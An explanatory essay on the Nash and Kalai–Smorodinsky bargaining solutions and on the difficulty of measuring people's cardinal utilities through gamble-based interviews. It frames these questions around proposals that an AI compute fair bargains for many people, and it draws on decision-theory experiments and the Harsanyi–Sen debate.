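# Measuring people's cardinal utilities to compute bargained outcomes for AI

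## What Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky need to know about each person

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for parties who could all gain by agreeing but want different agreements. Economists and mathematicians have studied such rules since 1950, mostly with trade and wages in mind. Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose that an AI serving many people should compute the bargain those people would fairly reach, and then pursue it. To do this, the AI would need numbers for how much each person gains from each outcome, and people are bad at providing them.

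Suppose an AI has 100 hours of work to divide between two people, Ana and Ben. Any split is possible, including fractions of an hour. If Ana and Ben cannot agree on a split, the AI works for neither.

### Rankings and cardinal utilities

Ana and Ben each prefer more hours to fewer. These are *ordinal preferences*, which rank outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. They rule out leaving hours unused but little else, because among the splits that use all 100, any that is better for Ana is worse for Ben.

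A *cardinal utility* assigns each outcome a number so that differences between the numbers can be compared. For example, going from 0 to 25 hours may be worth as much to Ben as going from 25 to 100. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. A warming from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice a warming from 10 to 20, and the same is true when both are measured in Fahrenheit. Converting one scale to the other means multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, which is called an *affine change*.

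The differences need to get their meaning from somewhere. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took it from choices under risk, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. His Mr. Smith may expect a Buick tomorrow, or a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. If Smith's preferences among such prospects meet a few consistency conditions, then there are numbers for which the utility of a gamble equals the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

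u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

If u has this property, so does a·u + b for any positive a, and no other rescaling does. Economists call a function with this property a von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility.

### The two solutions

Each possible agreement is a point on a plot with Ana's utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. Together, these points make up the *feasible set*, which includes gambles. In *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008), for example, a couple who cannot decide between the park and the movies can agree to toss a coin. With vNM utilities, the toss lies halfway between the two outings on the plot. The feasible set is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents.

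The *disagreement point* (d₁, d₂) is the pair of utilities the parties get if they do not agree. The *ideal point* (m₁, m₂) consists of the highest utility each party could get among feasible outcomes that leave neither party worse off than if they did not agree. Usually no agreement reaches the ideal point. Ana and Ben, for example, cannot both have all the hours.

The *Nash solution* is the feasible outcome, with nobody below the disagreement point, that has the largest product of gains:

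maximise (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) solution* is the efficient outcome that gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

"Efficient" means that no other feasible outcome is better for one party without being worse for another.

Nash derived the product rule from axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet, and proved that only this rule meets them all. Three of the axioms also hold for the KS solution, and Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, describes these three as mostly undisputed: the outcome is efficient, it does not depend on how the parties are labeled, and an affine change to one party's utilities does not change the agreement.

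The dispute is over Nash's remaining axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the chosen bargain to stay the same if other options are removed. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces it with *monotonicity*. Suppose new options raise, or at least do not lower, the most that one party can get at every level of utility for the other. Then that party must not end up with less. For two parties, exactly one solution again satisfies all the axioms.

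Each rule violates the other's axiom. Suppose Ana and Ben both value every hour equally, so both rules recommend 50 hours each. If Ben then turns out to have no use for more than 50 hours, the Nash solution stays at 50/50, which is still available. KS gives each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain, and Ben's has fallen from 100 hours to 50, so Ana now gets 66.7 hours and Ben gets 33.3. Ben loses almost 17 hours because of a change in how he values splits that neither rule would have picked.

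An example of the opposite failure has both utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, with disagreement at 0. The options are everything for Ana, everything for Ben, a compromise worth 2/3 to each, and lotteries among these. Both rules pick the compromise. Suppose a new option then becomes available, worth 1/2 to Ana and 1 to Ben. The KS solution still gives each of them 2/3. The Nash solution moves to the new option, because 1/2 × 1 is more than 2/3 × 2/3. This leaves Ana worse off, even though the change only added options. Steinerberger proved that the two solutions are never further apart on this scale than they are here, at a distance of √5/6, or about 0.37.

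### Dividing the hundred hours

Let x be the fraction of the hours that Ana gets, so Ben gets 1 − x. If they don't agree, neither gets any hours, so both disagreement utilities are 0.

Suppose first that utility is linear in hours for both people. The Nash product x(1 − x) has slope 1 − 2x, which is zero at x = 1/2. For KS, the most each person could get is all the hours, so m₁ = m₂ = 1 and the condition is x = 1 − x. Both solutions give each person 50 hours.

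Now let Ben's utility be the square root of his share, √(1 − x), and leave Ana's alone. Ben's first hours matter most to him: 25 of them already give him half the utility of the full 100. The word for this bend is *curvature*, the way a person's gain from one more unit changes as they get more. The Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x), and setting the slope to zero gives

√(1 − x) − x / (2√(1 − x)) = 0, so 2(1 − x) = x, so x = 2/3

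Ana gets 66.7 hours and Ben 33.3. The KS condition is

x = √(1 − x), so x² + x − 1 = 0, so x = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618

Ana gets 61.8 hours and Ben 38.2, and each has 61.8 percent of the utility that all 100 hours would bring.

Ben gets less than half because his utility is a square root. Moving one hour from him to Ana, starting at 50/50, raises her gain by 2 percent and lowers his by only about 1 percent, because his curve has flattened by that point, so the product of their gains rises. The product keeps rising until an hour makes the same percentage difference to both (1.5 percent), which happens when Ana has 66.7 hours. Kıbrıs finds the same two-thirds share for the European Union in a tariff negotiation with a candidate country whose utility is a square root. If both sides have square roots, the split there returns to even. Kıbrıs also cites a general result by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler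 that a party's Nash payoff rises as its opponent becomes more risk-averse, which in vNM terms means that the opponent's curve bends more strongly.

Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten changes neither outcome. The Nash product becomes 10x√(1 − x), which is ten times as high everywhere and peaks at the same x. KS divides Ben's utility by his best possible utility, which also rises from 1 to 10, so the result is still √(1 − x). Adding a constant to his utilities has no effect either, because it raises his disagreement utility by the same amount. The table compares several versions of Ben, with Ana's utility linear throughout. The last column shows a rule that maximises the plain sum of the two utilities.

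| Ben's utility from a share s | Ana's hours, Nash | Ana's hours, KS | Ana's hours, largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 50.0 | 50.0 | any split |
| 10s | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| √s | 66.7 | 61.8 | 75.0 |
| 10√s + 3 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 0 |
| ∛s | 75.0 | 68.2 | 80.8 |

All five versions of Ben rank the splits identically, so ordinal information could not tell them apart. Maximising the sum, as in the sum column, requires knowing whether Ana's unit and Ben's unit are the same size, and their individual choices don't reveal that. The two bargaining solutions don't need this comparison because they are invariant to the size of each person's unit.

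In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through the same square-root division and gets the same figures, but mistakenly says that the KS solution gives up invariance to scale. KS divides each person's gain by their largest possible gain, so the unit cancels. The only one of Nash's axioms it gives up is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### What someone has to estimate

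Each person's utilities can have any unit and zero point, but three other things must be measured, and the first is curvature. When the AI is dividing hours, curvature is the shape of the line that plots the person's utility against hours. When the outcomes are not amounts, as with four different plans for a town, the equivalent is where each plan falls between the person's best and worst. The second-best plan, for example, might be nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

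Both solutions also need the value of each person's disagreement point, measured on the same scale as that person's other utilities. In the example above, the disagreement point was zero hours for both people. Suppose instead that without an agreement Ben would still get 20 of the hours and Ana none, with both utilities linear again. If x is Ana's hours, the Nash product is x(80 − x), which peaks at x = 40, so Ana gets 40 hours and Ben 60. The KS solution is the same. Ben gets 10 more hours than he would if his disagreement point were zero.

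The KS solution also needs each person's best attainable outcome, which depends partly on other people's utilities. In the example just given, Ana's best is 80 hours and no longer 100, because the ideal point counts only outcomes that leave Ben at least as well off as disagreement would. This is simple arithmetic when the bargain is over hours, but when an AI could do a great many things for a great many people, it is not obvious what the best attainable outcome for any of them would be. The Nash solution doesn't need this figure, but it does depend on how steep each person's utility curve is around the eventual bargain, relative to the utility they have gained by then, so a mistake about curvature directly affects the split.

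The theory offers little help with any of this. In Nash's worked example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. Nash simply posits their eighteen utilities, one per man and object, and calculates the solution from them. Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. Nash also assumes that each bargainer "has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Kıbrıs acknowledges the gap more openly, writing that finding the payoffs in the tariff negotiation would take an empirical study, "which (not surprisingly) we will not carry out here".

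### Bargains as a target for AI

The proposals to let an AI compute such bargains start from the same point. The idea has some standing in technical research. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists bargaining objectives among the ways to train AI for people whose preferences conflict, and names a method called Pessimistic Nash Bargaining. The more ambitious proposals are about what a very powerful AI should aim for on everyone's behalf.

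John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, recommends aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as people in every area) to a process "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". John mentions two approaches as attempts at this ideal, bargaining theory and quadratic voting, in which people can buy extra votes on an issue at a rising price. The attraction is that the outcome would respond to how much people care as well as how many do, so a small group with an unusual and strongly held value would keep some of what it wants. John has also called for a "bargain solver", a tool that would find the best compromise for a group. In John's sketch of how it might work, everyone rates the outcomes from 1 to 10, and the outcome with the highest product of ratings wins.

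John admits to fudging some details in that sketch, and an important one is that the product rule applies to gains over disagreement, not to raw ratings. Suppose two people rate one outcome 1 and 10 and another 3 and 3, on a scale from 1 to 10. Multiplying the raw ratings selects the first outcome, by 10 to 9. If they had used a scale from 0 to 9, each rating would be one lower, and the same method would select the second outcome, by 4 to 0. If we don't subtract the disagreement point, we lose the invariance that makes the Nash solution attractive.

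Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a more formal scheme for an AI with several users, which defines the social optimum recursively. For one person, the optimum is whatever that person wants most. For a larger group, it is the Nash bargain, and each person's disagreement point is the lowest utility they would get from the optimum of any group with one member removed. In a second version, the disagreement point is everyone's death, and Kosoy leans towards the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it better protects someone whom millions of others would like to see suffer. The first version assumes each person's utility function is known. For the second, Kosoy looks to value learning, in which an AI infers what a person wants. Kosoy concedes that even if this worked for a single user, several users would have reasons to misstate their utilities, and suggests giving each user an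 "AI lawyer" as a partial remedy.

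## Measuring utility through choices between gambles

Nash's definition of utility suggests measuring it by offering people gambles and seeing which ones they take. Decision analysts have built several interview methods on this idea. The methods all give the same utilities for someone who follows the theory exactly, but they give different utilities for most people, and some of the differences are large.

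### From gambles to a scale

Nash's formula, which makes a gamble worth the weighted average of its prizes' utilities, is called the *expected-utility rule*. To see how it produces a scale, offer Ben a choice between 25 hours of the AI's work for certain and a gamble that pays all 100 hours with probability p and none otherwise. He will take the gamble if p is close to 1 and the 25 hours if p is close to 0. Suppose he switches at p = 0.5. If we give no hours a utility of 0 and 100 hours a utility of 1, then

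u(25) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Whatever numbers we give the two ends, 25 hours lies halfway between them.

The rule holds if Ben's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, which *A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem* (Abdellaoui, 2002) sets out. Ben can rank any two gambles, and his rankings do not go in circles. If he prefers one gamble to another, a small enough chance of getting something else instead does not reverse that preference. And if he prefers gamble P to gamble Q, he also prefers a 30 percent chance of P to a 30 percent chance of Q, as long as the other 70 percent brings the same thing in both cases. Economists call this last condition *independence*, and many people violate it in experiments.

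### Three interviews with Ben

Suppose Ben's utility is the square root of his share of the hours, as in the earlier example, and he answers every question perfectly. An analyst who does not know his utility could find it in three ways.

The *probability-equivalent method*, which health researchers call the standard gamble, keeps the outcomes fixed and varies the probability. The analyst asks Ben what chance of getting all 100 hours, and otherwise nothing, would be exactly as good as 25 hours for certain. He answers 50 percent for 25 hours, 71 percent for 50 hours and 87 percent for 75 hours. These probabilities are his utilities for those amounts.

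The *certainty-equivalent method* keeps the probability fixed and varies the certain outcome. The common version uses bisection, so every gamble is a coin toss. The analyst first asks Ben what certain number of hours is as good as a toss between 0 and 100 hours. He says 25, so 25 hours gets a utility of 0.5. He values a toss between 0 and 25 hours at 6.25 hours, so 6.25 hours gets 0.25. He values a toss between 25 and 100 hours at 56.25 hours, so 56.25 hours gets 0.75. The analyst can check these answers by asking about a toss between 6.25 and 56.25 hours, which Ben should again value at 25 hours.

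Both methods compare a gamble with a certainty, and both use the probability in the calculation. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a *trade-off method* that does neither. Ben now compares two gambles on the same coin:

- 16 hours on heads, 4 hours on tails
- X hours on heads, nothing on tails

The analyst asks Ben how large X must be to make up for losing the 4 hours, and he says 36. The analyst then replaces 16 with 36 and asks again, and Ben says 64. After one more round, he says 100. The steps from 16 to 36, from 36 to 64 and from 64 to 100 each make up for the same loss, so each should be worth the same to him.

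To prove it, let p be the probability of heads. Ben's first two answers mean that

p·u(36) + (1 − p)·u(0) = p·u(16) + (1 − p)·u(4)

p·u(64) + (1 − p)·u(0) = p·u(36) + (1 − p)·u(4)

Moving the terms for heads to the left and those for tails to the right gives

p·[u(36) − u(16)] = (1 − p)·[u(4) − u(0)]

p·[u(64) − u(36)] = (1 − p)·[u(4) − u(0)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal. Dividing both by p gives u(36) − u(16) = u(64) − u(36), so the analyst does not need to know p. The analyst could replace the coin with an election, or tell Ben that he will "probably" get the first prize, as long as he interprets the word the same way every time.

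Now suppose Ben is wary of coin tosses and treats the better side as if it had only a 40 percent chance. In the trade-off interview, he needs more to make up for the 4 hours, so his answers change to 49 and then 100. The steps from 16 to 49 and from 49 to 100 still add equal amounts to his true utility, because the square roots of 16, 49 and 100 are 4, 7 and 10. But in the certainty-equivalent interview, he would accept 16 hours in place of a toss between 0 and 100, so the analyst would record a utility of 0.5 for an amount whose true utility is 0.4. If the analyst then drew a power curve through that point, the Nash solution would give Ben about 27 hours instead of 33.

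### Three distortions

Ben's wariness is a case of *probability weighting*, which is part of prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In the later version that Abdellaoui works with, a gamble with a better prize x and a worse prize z is worth

w(p)·u(x) + (1 − w(p))·u(z)

where w turns the stated probability of the better prize into the weight that a person gives it. Wakker and Deneffe report that people on average overweight probabilities below about one third and underweight those above it. A coin toss therefore looks worse than it should, and the certainty-equivalent method makes the utility curve too bent. In the probability-equivalent interview, Ben would ask for more than a 50 percent chance before giving up 25 hours, and this again bends the curve too much. For outcomes near the bottom of his scale, the error would go the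 other way.

The weighting is strongest near 0 and 1, so people overvalue certain outcomes, which is called the *certainty effect*. The best-known evidence is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. But the second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both sides, so independence implies that people should not switch from the safer option to the riskier one. Both older methods compare a gamble with a certain outcome, so the effect lowers the certain amounts people accept and raises the probabilities they demand. Both changes make the measured curve bend too much.

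*Loss aversion* means that losses weigh more than gains of the same size, which may also help explain why people ask more to sell a thing than they would pay for it. It can enter the probability-equivalent interview if Ben comes to think of the 25 hours as already his. The gamble then offers a chance of gaining 75 hours and a risk of losing 25. On his utility scale the gain and the loss are both 0.5. If losses count double, he is indifferent when

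p × 0.5 = (1 − p) × 2 × 0.5, so p = 2/3

and the analyst records a utility of 0.67 for 25 hours, when the truth is 0.5.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, found signs of this shift. They asked people for a certainty equivalent and later for the matching probability equivalent, or the reverse. Someone who values a coin toss between 0 and 100 hours at 25 hours should later name 50 percent as the chance of 100 hours that makes the gamble worth 25. Probability weighting doesn't affect this test, because a person gives 50 percent the same weight both times. People's answers were seriously inconsistent in all four experiments, which covered gains and losses and both orders of questioning. The gap between the two methods depended strongly on how cautious people were initially and on whether they faced gains or losses. Hershey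 and Schoemaker considered explanations including random error, anchoring, regret and deliberate misstatement, but none of these alone could explain the pattern. A shift of reference point could explain it, if people who are asked for a probability treat the certain amount as theirs.

One remedy is to drop the certain option and have people compare two lotteries, as McCord and de Neufville did in *Lottery Equivalents* (1986). This avoids the certainty effect, but the analyst still calculates utilities from the stated probabilities, so some of the distortion remains.

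### Years of life and money

Wakker and Deneffe tried their method and both older ones on the same people. In the first experiment, 54 students and medical residents imagined that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose between two operations. How long they would live depended on both the disease and the operation. The scale started at 6 years, and a difference between 2 and 5 years served the same purpose as Ben's 4 hours. The experimenters gave participants only a vague idea of the probabilities, to test the method under difficult conditions.

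Thirteen people gave answers that the experimenters could not use. The other 41 named, on average, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. These values are equally spaced in utility, but the gaps between them grow, so each additional year is worth a little less than the one before. The certainty-equivalent method put the midpoint of the same utility scale at 15.2 years instead of 17.0, which implies a more sharply curved utility function.

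In the second experiment, 42 finance researchers and economics students answered questions about investments whose returns depended on an election, with sums in the hundreds of thousands of marks or guilders. For the 36 who gave usable answers, the trade-off and certainty-equivalent methods gave nearly the same midpoint of utility, at 47.5 and 46.2 percent of the way up the money range. The difference was not statistically significant.

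The probability-equivalent method stood out in both experiments. For someone who obeys expected utility theory, the three numbers in each row of this table would be equal.

| Utility by the trade-off method | Probability equivalent, years of life | Probability equivalent, money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Wakker and Deneffe concluded that utility is about as curved for years of life as for money, and that people depart further from expected utility when their life is at stake. An analyst who relied on the probability equivalents would instead conclude that utility is far more curved for years of life. The choices were hypothetical, though. Everyone also answered the trade-off questions first, so tiredness or practice may account for some of the difference between the two methods' results.

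The trade-off method also has drawbacks. Its questions are harder to grasp at first, and 16 participants seem to have avoided the effort by adding the same amount each time, which makes any utility curve look straight. Each question also uses the previous answer, so errors carry over. If Ben said 40 instead of 36 in the first round and made no errors after that, his next answer would be 69 instead of 64. Wakker and Deneffe estimate that the typical error in the ninth answer is three times that in the first.

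For an AI that has to compare whole futures, a bigger limitation may be that the method needs outcomes that can be adjusted finely. Ben can name a number of hours that makes two gambles equal, but if the outcomes are four plans for a town, there may be no plan that is exactly good enough to do this. The probability-equivalent method still works in this case because it only adjusts a probability, but its results deviated most in these experiments.

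### Correcting the answers with prospect theory

If we know how people's answers are biased, we may be able to correct them afterwards. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed corrections for both of the older methods. They point out that analysts had traditionally used expected utility both to work out which decision is best for a client and to interpret the client's answers. One can keep expected utility for choosing the decision and use prospect theory to interpret the answers. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods.

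Take the interview in which Ben answered 67 percent because he thought of the 25 hours as his. Leaving out probability weighting, and writing λ for how much more losses count than gains, prospect theory implies

u(25) = p / (p + λ(1 − p))

With p = 2/3 and λ = 2, this gives 0.5, which is Ben's true utility.

This correction requires a value for λ, and a full correction also requires the weighting function. If nobody has measured these for Ben, they have to be averages from other people. But if a person weighs gains and losses equally and answers 67 percent, their utility is 0.67, and the same correction would lower it to 0.5. Some researchers use a simpler repair, replacing the probability of one half with one third because people on average give one third its proper weight. Wakker and Deneffe had already objected that this does not remove the distortion for any particular individual.

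Individuals seem to differ a lot in their own data. In the money experiment, the certainty-equivalent method gave consistently more bent curves than the trade-off method for ten people and consistently less bent curves for nine. A correction that straightens everyone's curve would help the ten but make the errors worse for the nine. These errors would not average out in a bargain, because each person's share depends on their own curve. Abdellaoui's method could avoid this problem by deriving each person's own weighting function from their choices among lotteries. The prizes can be anything, including health states or houses, but each person would have to answer more questions.

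### Risk or complexity

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked whether these distortions have much to do with risk. Participants put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes with $25 each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one random box. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they would receive the average of all the boxes. The mirror in this example pays $22.50 for certain, so it is worth exactly that amount whatever a person's attitude to risk.

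The 184 online participants in the main experiment undervalued mirrors with many full boxes and overvalued those with few, much as they did with lotteries. The pattern that economists usually attribute to probability weighting was 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80 percent as strong. People who showed these patterns strongly in one version tended to show them strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes made when something is hard to value.

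*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) attributes Oprea's results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. The rest mostly valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21 percent of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing 10 percent of $25 above 90 percent of it, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments. He also showed how careless answers can look like probability weighting. A 10 percent chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, which is near the bottom of the answer scale, so random answers will usually be too high, and for a 90 percent chance they will usually be too low.

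Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the critics' result depends on using medians. Even among people who made no comprehension errors, the average valuation of mirrors was off in the direction prospect theory predicts. This does not settle the dispute, because a few careless answers can shift an average without changing the median. A replication by Li, Liu, Niu and Wang supports the critics. Wu (2025), one of the critics, reports that more than 90 percent of participants valued mirrors correctly when the experimenters read the instructions aloud, compared with 61 percent when they did not. With spoken instructions, valuations of lotteries still resembled what prospect theory predicts.

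With careful explanation, most of the effect in mirrors seems to go away, but the distortions in lotteries remain. However, an AI that interviewed the general public could not count on people listening carefully, and confusion causes other errors. If Ben paid little attention when asked what a toss between 0 and 100 hours is worth, his answer would drift from 25 towards the middle of the scale. His curve would then look straighter than it is, and he would gain from this in the Nash division.

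Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that similar distortions occur without risk, but thinks Oprea drew the wrong conclusion from this. Kahneman and Tversky already regarded the distortions as irrational and derived them from general features of perception. Wakker sees this as a reason to remove them from people's answers, as the 2001 corrections do. Oprea also holds that policy should not accommodate them. So neither would want an AI to treat probability weighting as part of what a person wants.

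*Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (Dong and Mononen, 2026) models the value of a gamble as its expected utility plus a term that depends only on how probability is divided among the outcomes. Under certain conditions, this term acts as a penalty for complexity. If people behave this way, the penalty in the older methods applies only to the gamble, not to the certain outcome. In the trade-off method, both gambles divide probability in the same way, so the penalty cancels along with the probability.

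### Asking the same question twice

Even people who understand a question may answer it differently the next time. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeatedly gave participants the same pairs of lotteries and confirmed an earlier finding that people's choices keep varying. The variation was related to conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of the most extreme prizes. Task difficulty and mental load did not explain it.

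If such changes were only noise, an analyst could ask each question several times and take the average. But some people may be mixing their choices on purpose. Expected utility theory rules out a preference for mixing, because a coin toss between two lotteries can never be better than the better of the two. These people may have no exact number of hours at which one gamble becomes as good as another. Ben might sometimes take the gamble and sometimes refuse it when the certain alternative is anywhere from 20 to 30 hours, and the analyst would have to choose a number from that range for him.

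## Whether the measured numbers show strength of preference or attitude to risk

Suppose the interviews correctly establish that Ben's vNM utility is the square root of his share of the hours. Two very different people could have given his answers. Sated Ben has a few urgent jobs for the AI and less and less use for it afterwards, so going from 0 to 25 hours helps him as much as going from 25 to 100. Cautious Ben has a hundred equally useful jobs, so going from 25 to 100 hours helps him three times as much as going from 0 to 25. But he hates gambling, and he values a coin toss between 0 and 100 hours the same as a guaranteed 25 hours.

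*Strength of preference* is how much a person prefers one outcome to another, judged without reference to gambles. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100 hours. Each values every hour equally, but Ben is more cautious about risk. The Nash solution gives Ben 33.3 hours and Ana 66.7, even though the division involves no gamble.

### Utility as a summary of choices

Most economists since the 1950s would say that the two Bens have the same utility function. *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* (Wakker 1994) traces this view through the literature. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that utilities derived from risky choices are "not in any sense to be interpreted as some intrinsic amount of good". A 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa lists the idea that they represent strength of preference as a fallacy. Daniel Ellsberg emphasised in 1954 that attitude to risk differs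 from the falling value of additional units, and William Baumol took a similar view in 1958. *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker 2005) summarises the consensus that vNM utility is cardinal in the mathematical sense but is not the index of goodness that late nineteenth-century economists had in mind.

On this view, a utility of 0.5 for 25 hours means only that Ben is indifferent between 25 hours and the coin toss. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, think this leaves out something real, and they illustrate it with a story from the philosopher Bengt Hansson. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of and refuses to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he is averse to risk. The gambler disagrees, saying that his job has made him neutral to risk but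 he has almost no use for a second or third copy. Someone else might refuse the same swap because they dislike gambling. We can tell these two reasons apart even if we can't say exactly how strong either one is.

Defenders of the consensus can answer that utilities are only meant to describe choices, so it doesn't matter if one description fits both people. But as Stefánsson and Bradley point out, anyone who uses utilities to recommend policies has to assume that the utilities exist before the recommended choice is made. An AI computing a bargain would have to assume this too, because it would use Ben's choices among gambles to settle how many hours he gets, which he was never asked to gamble on.

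### Two functions for one person

In the 1970s and 1980s, some decision analysts responded by measuring two functions. One is a strength-of-preference function v, whose differences show how big an improvement is. The other is the vNM utility u, and a transformation f connects them:

u(x) = f(v(x))

In *Relative Risk Aversion* (1982), Dyer and Sarin argued that conventional measures of risk attitude mix strength of preference with attitude to risk. They proposed measuring attitude to risk by comparing u with v. If f, the function that converts v into u, is a straight line, a person is neutral to risk relative to their strength of preference. If f flattens as v rises, as a square root does, they are averse to risk relative to their strength of preference.

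Sated Ben is neutral in this sense, because he would accept 25 hours in place of the toss, and 25 is halfway between 0 and 100 on his own scale of strength. For cautious Ben, the halfway point is 50 hours, so he gives up a lot to avoid the risk when he accepts 25. The table adds two more versions of Ben. Ana's strength of preference is linear in hours and she is neutral to risk, so her two functions are the same.

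| Ben's strength of preference for a share s | Transformation f | Ben's vNM utility | Ana's hours, Nash with vNM utility | Ana's hours, Nash with strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (cautious Ben) | √v | √s | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| s^(3/4) | v^(2/3) | √s | 66.7 | 57.1 |
| √s (sated Ben) | v | √s | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| s^(1/4) | v² | √s | 66.7 | 80.0 |

The Ben in the last row is more willing to gamble than his fading interest in extra hours would suggest, and this raises his share from 20 hours to 33.3. If the formula describes people correctly, all four Bens answer every question about gambles identically. To tell them apart, the analyst has to ask each Ben directly which of two improvements he considers bigger. Many economists regard the answers as meaningless because they rest on introspection rather than observed choice.

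### Harsanyi, Sen and the meaning of well-being

The economist John Harsanyi, who wanted a stronger justification for utilitarianism, thought that no second function was needed. His Aggregation Theorem of 1955 assumes that each person's ranking of gambles satisfies expected utility theory, that society's ranking does too, and that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, society ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is better for somebody. Under these assumptions, society's ranking maximises a sum of individual vNM utilities, given suitable units. Harsanyi concluded that the right policy is the one with the largest total well-being.

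Amartya Sen objected that the theorem is about vNM utilities, and that "there is no obligation" to use them when talking about welfare. John Weymark later made the objection more formal. Suppose cautious Ben's well-being is proportional to his hours, so it equals the square of his vNM utility. Total well-being for him and Ana is then u(Ana) + u(Ben)², which is not a sum of vNM utilities. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either scale, since both rank Ben's outcomes the same way. Harsanyi seems to have missed the difficulty. He called Sen's proposal a "camouflage operation" that would hide utilitarianism behind different words.

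Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" ever had a scale of its own. If someone moving cubic packages asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide, the answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Ordinary usage doesn't settle this, although it does settle which of two cubes is bigger. Greaves thinks "well-being" was similarly imprecise before decision theory. People knew which lives were better and some rough facts about differences in well-being, for example that $100 helps a poor person more than a comfortable one, but nothing fixed an exact scale. Harsanyi was therefore free to choose any scale that fitted what people already meant, and his theorem could then show that utilitarianism on that scale is true.

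If well-being is happiness, one could also measure it by counting the distinguishable steps between two levels, or by using whatever quantity in the brain happiness depends on. Greaves doubts that either scale would track how much a change matters to someone. There might be many tiny steps between two states that we would judge nearly equal. The vNM scale at least comes from judgments of how good various gambles are, so it has some connection with importance. Greaves regards this part of the argument as tentative.

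The argument also gives only limited support to the numbers an AI could collect. Greaves works with rankings of how good a gamble is *for* a person, while an AI that interviews people learns which gamble they prefer. These rankings match if well-being consists in getting what one prefers. But if cautious Ben's hatred of coin tosses is a quirk that has little to do with his well-being, his answers don't reveal even the scale that Greaves has in mind.

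In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) imagine an observer who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by adding up people's well-being, measured on a scale that doesn't depend on gambles. If the observer can extend this ranking to gambles while keeping to Harsanyi's conditions, the well-being numbers must be vNM utilities. This is because moving one unit of well-being from Ben to Ana leaves the total unchanged, however much each of them had before, so it must leave the sum of vNM utilities unchanged too. That is only possible if a unit of well-being always corresponds to the same amount of vNM utility, which makes the two scales linearly related.

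The result is a problem for anyone who wants to add up strengths of preference. Suppose the observer adds Ana's hours to Ben's. Every division of the 100 hours has the same total, so if the observer follows expected utility theory, he is indifferent between a certain split of 60 for Ana and 40 for Ben and a coin toss for all the hours. But Ana prefers the split because 60 hours are better than an even chance of 100. Ben, who is cautious, prefers it because he gets 40 hours and would have accepted 25 instead of the toss. The observer has to either overrule a preference they share or give up expected utility theory.

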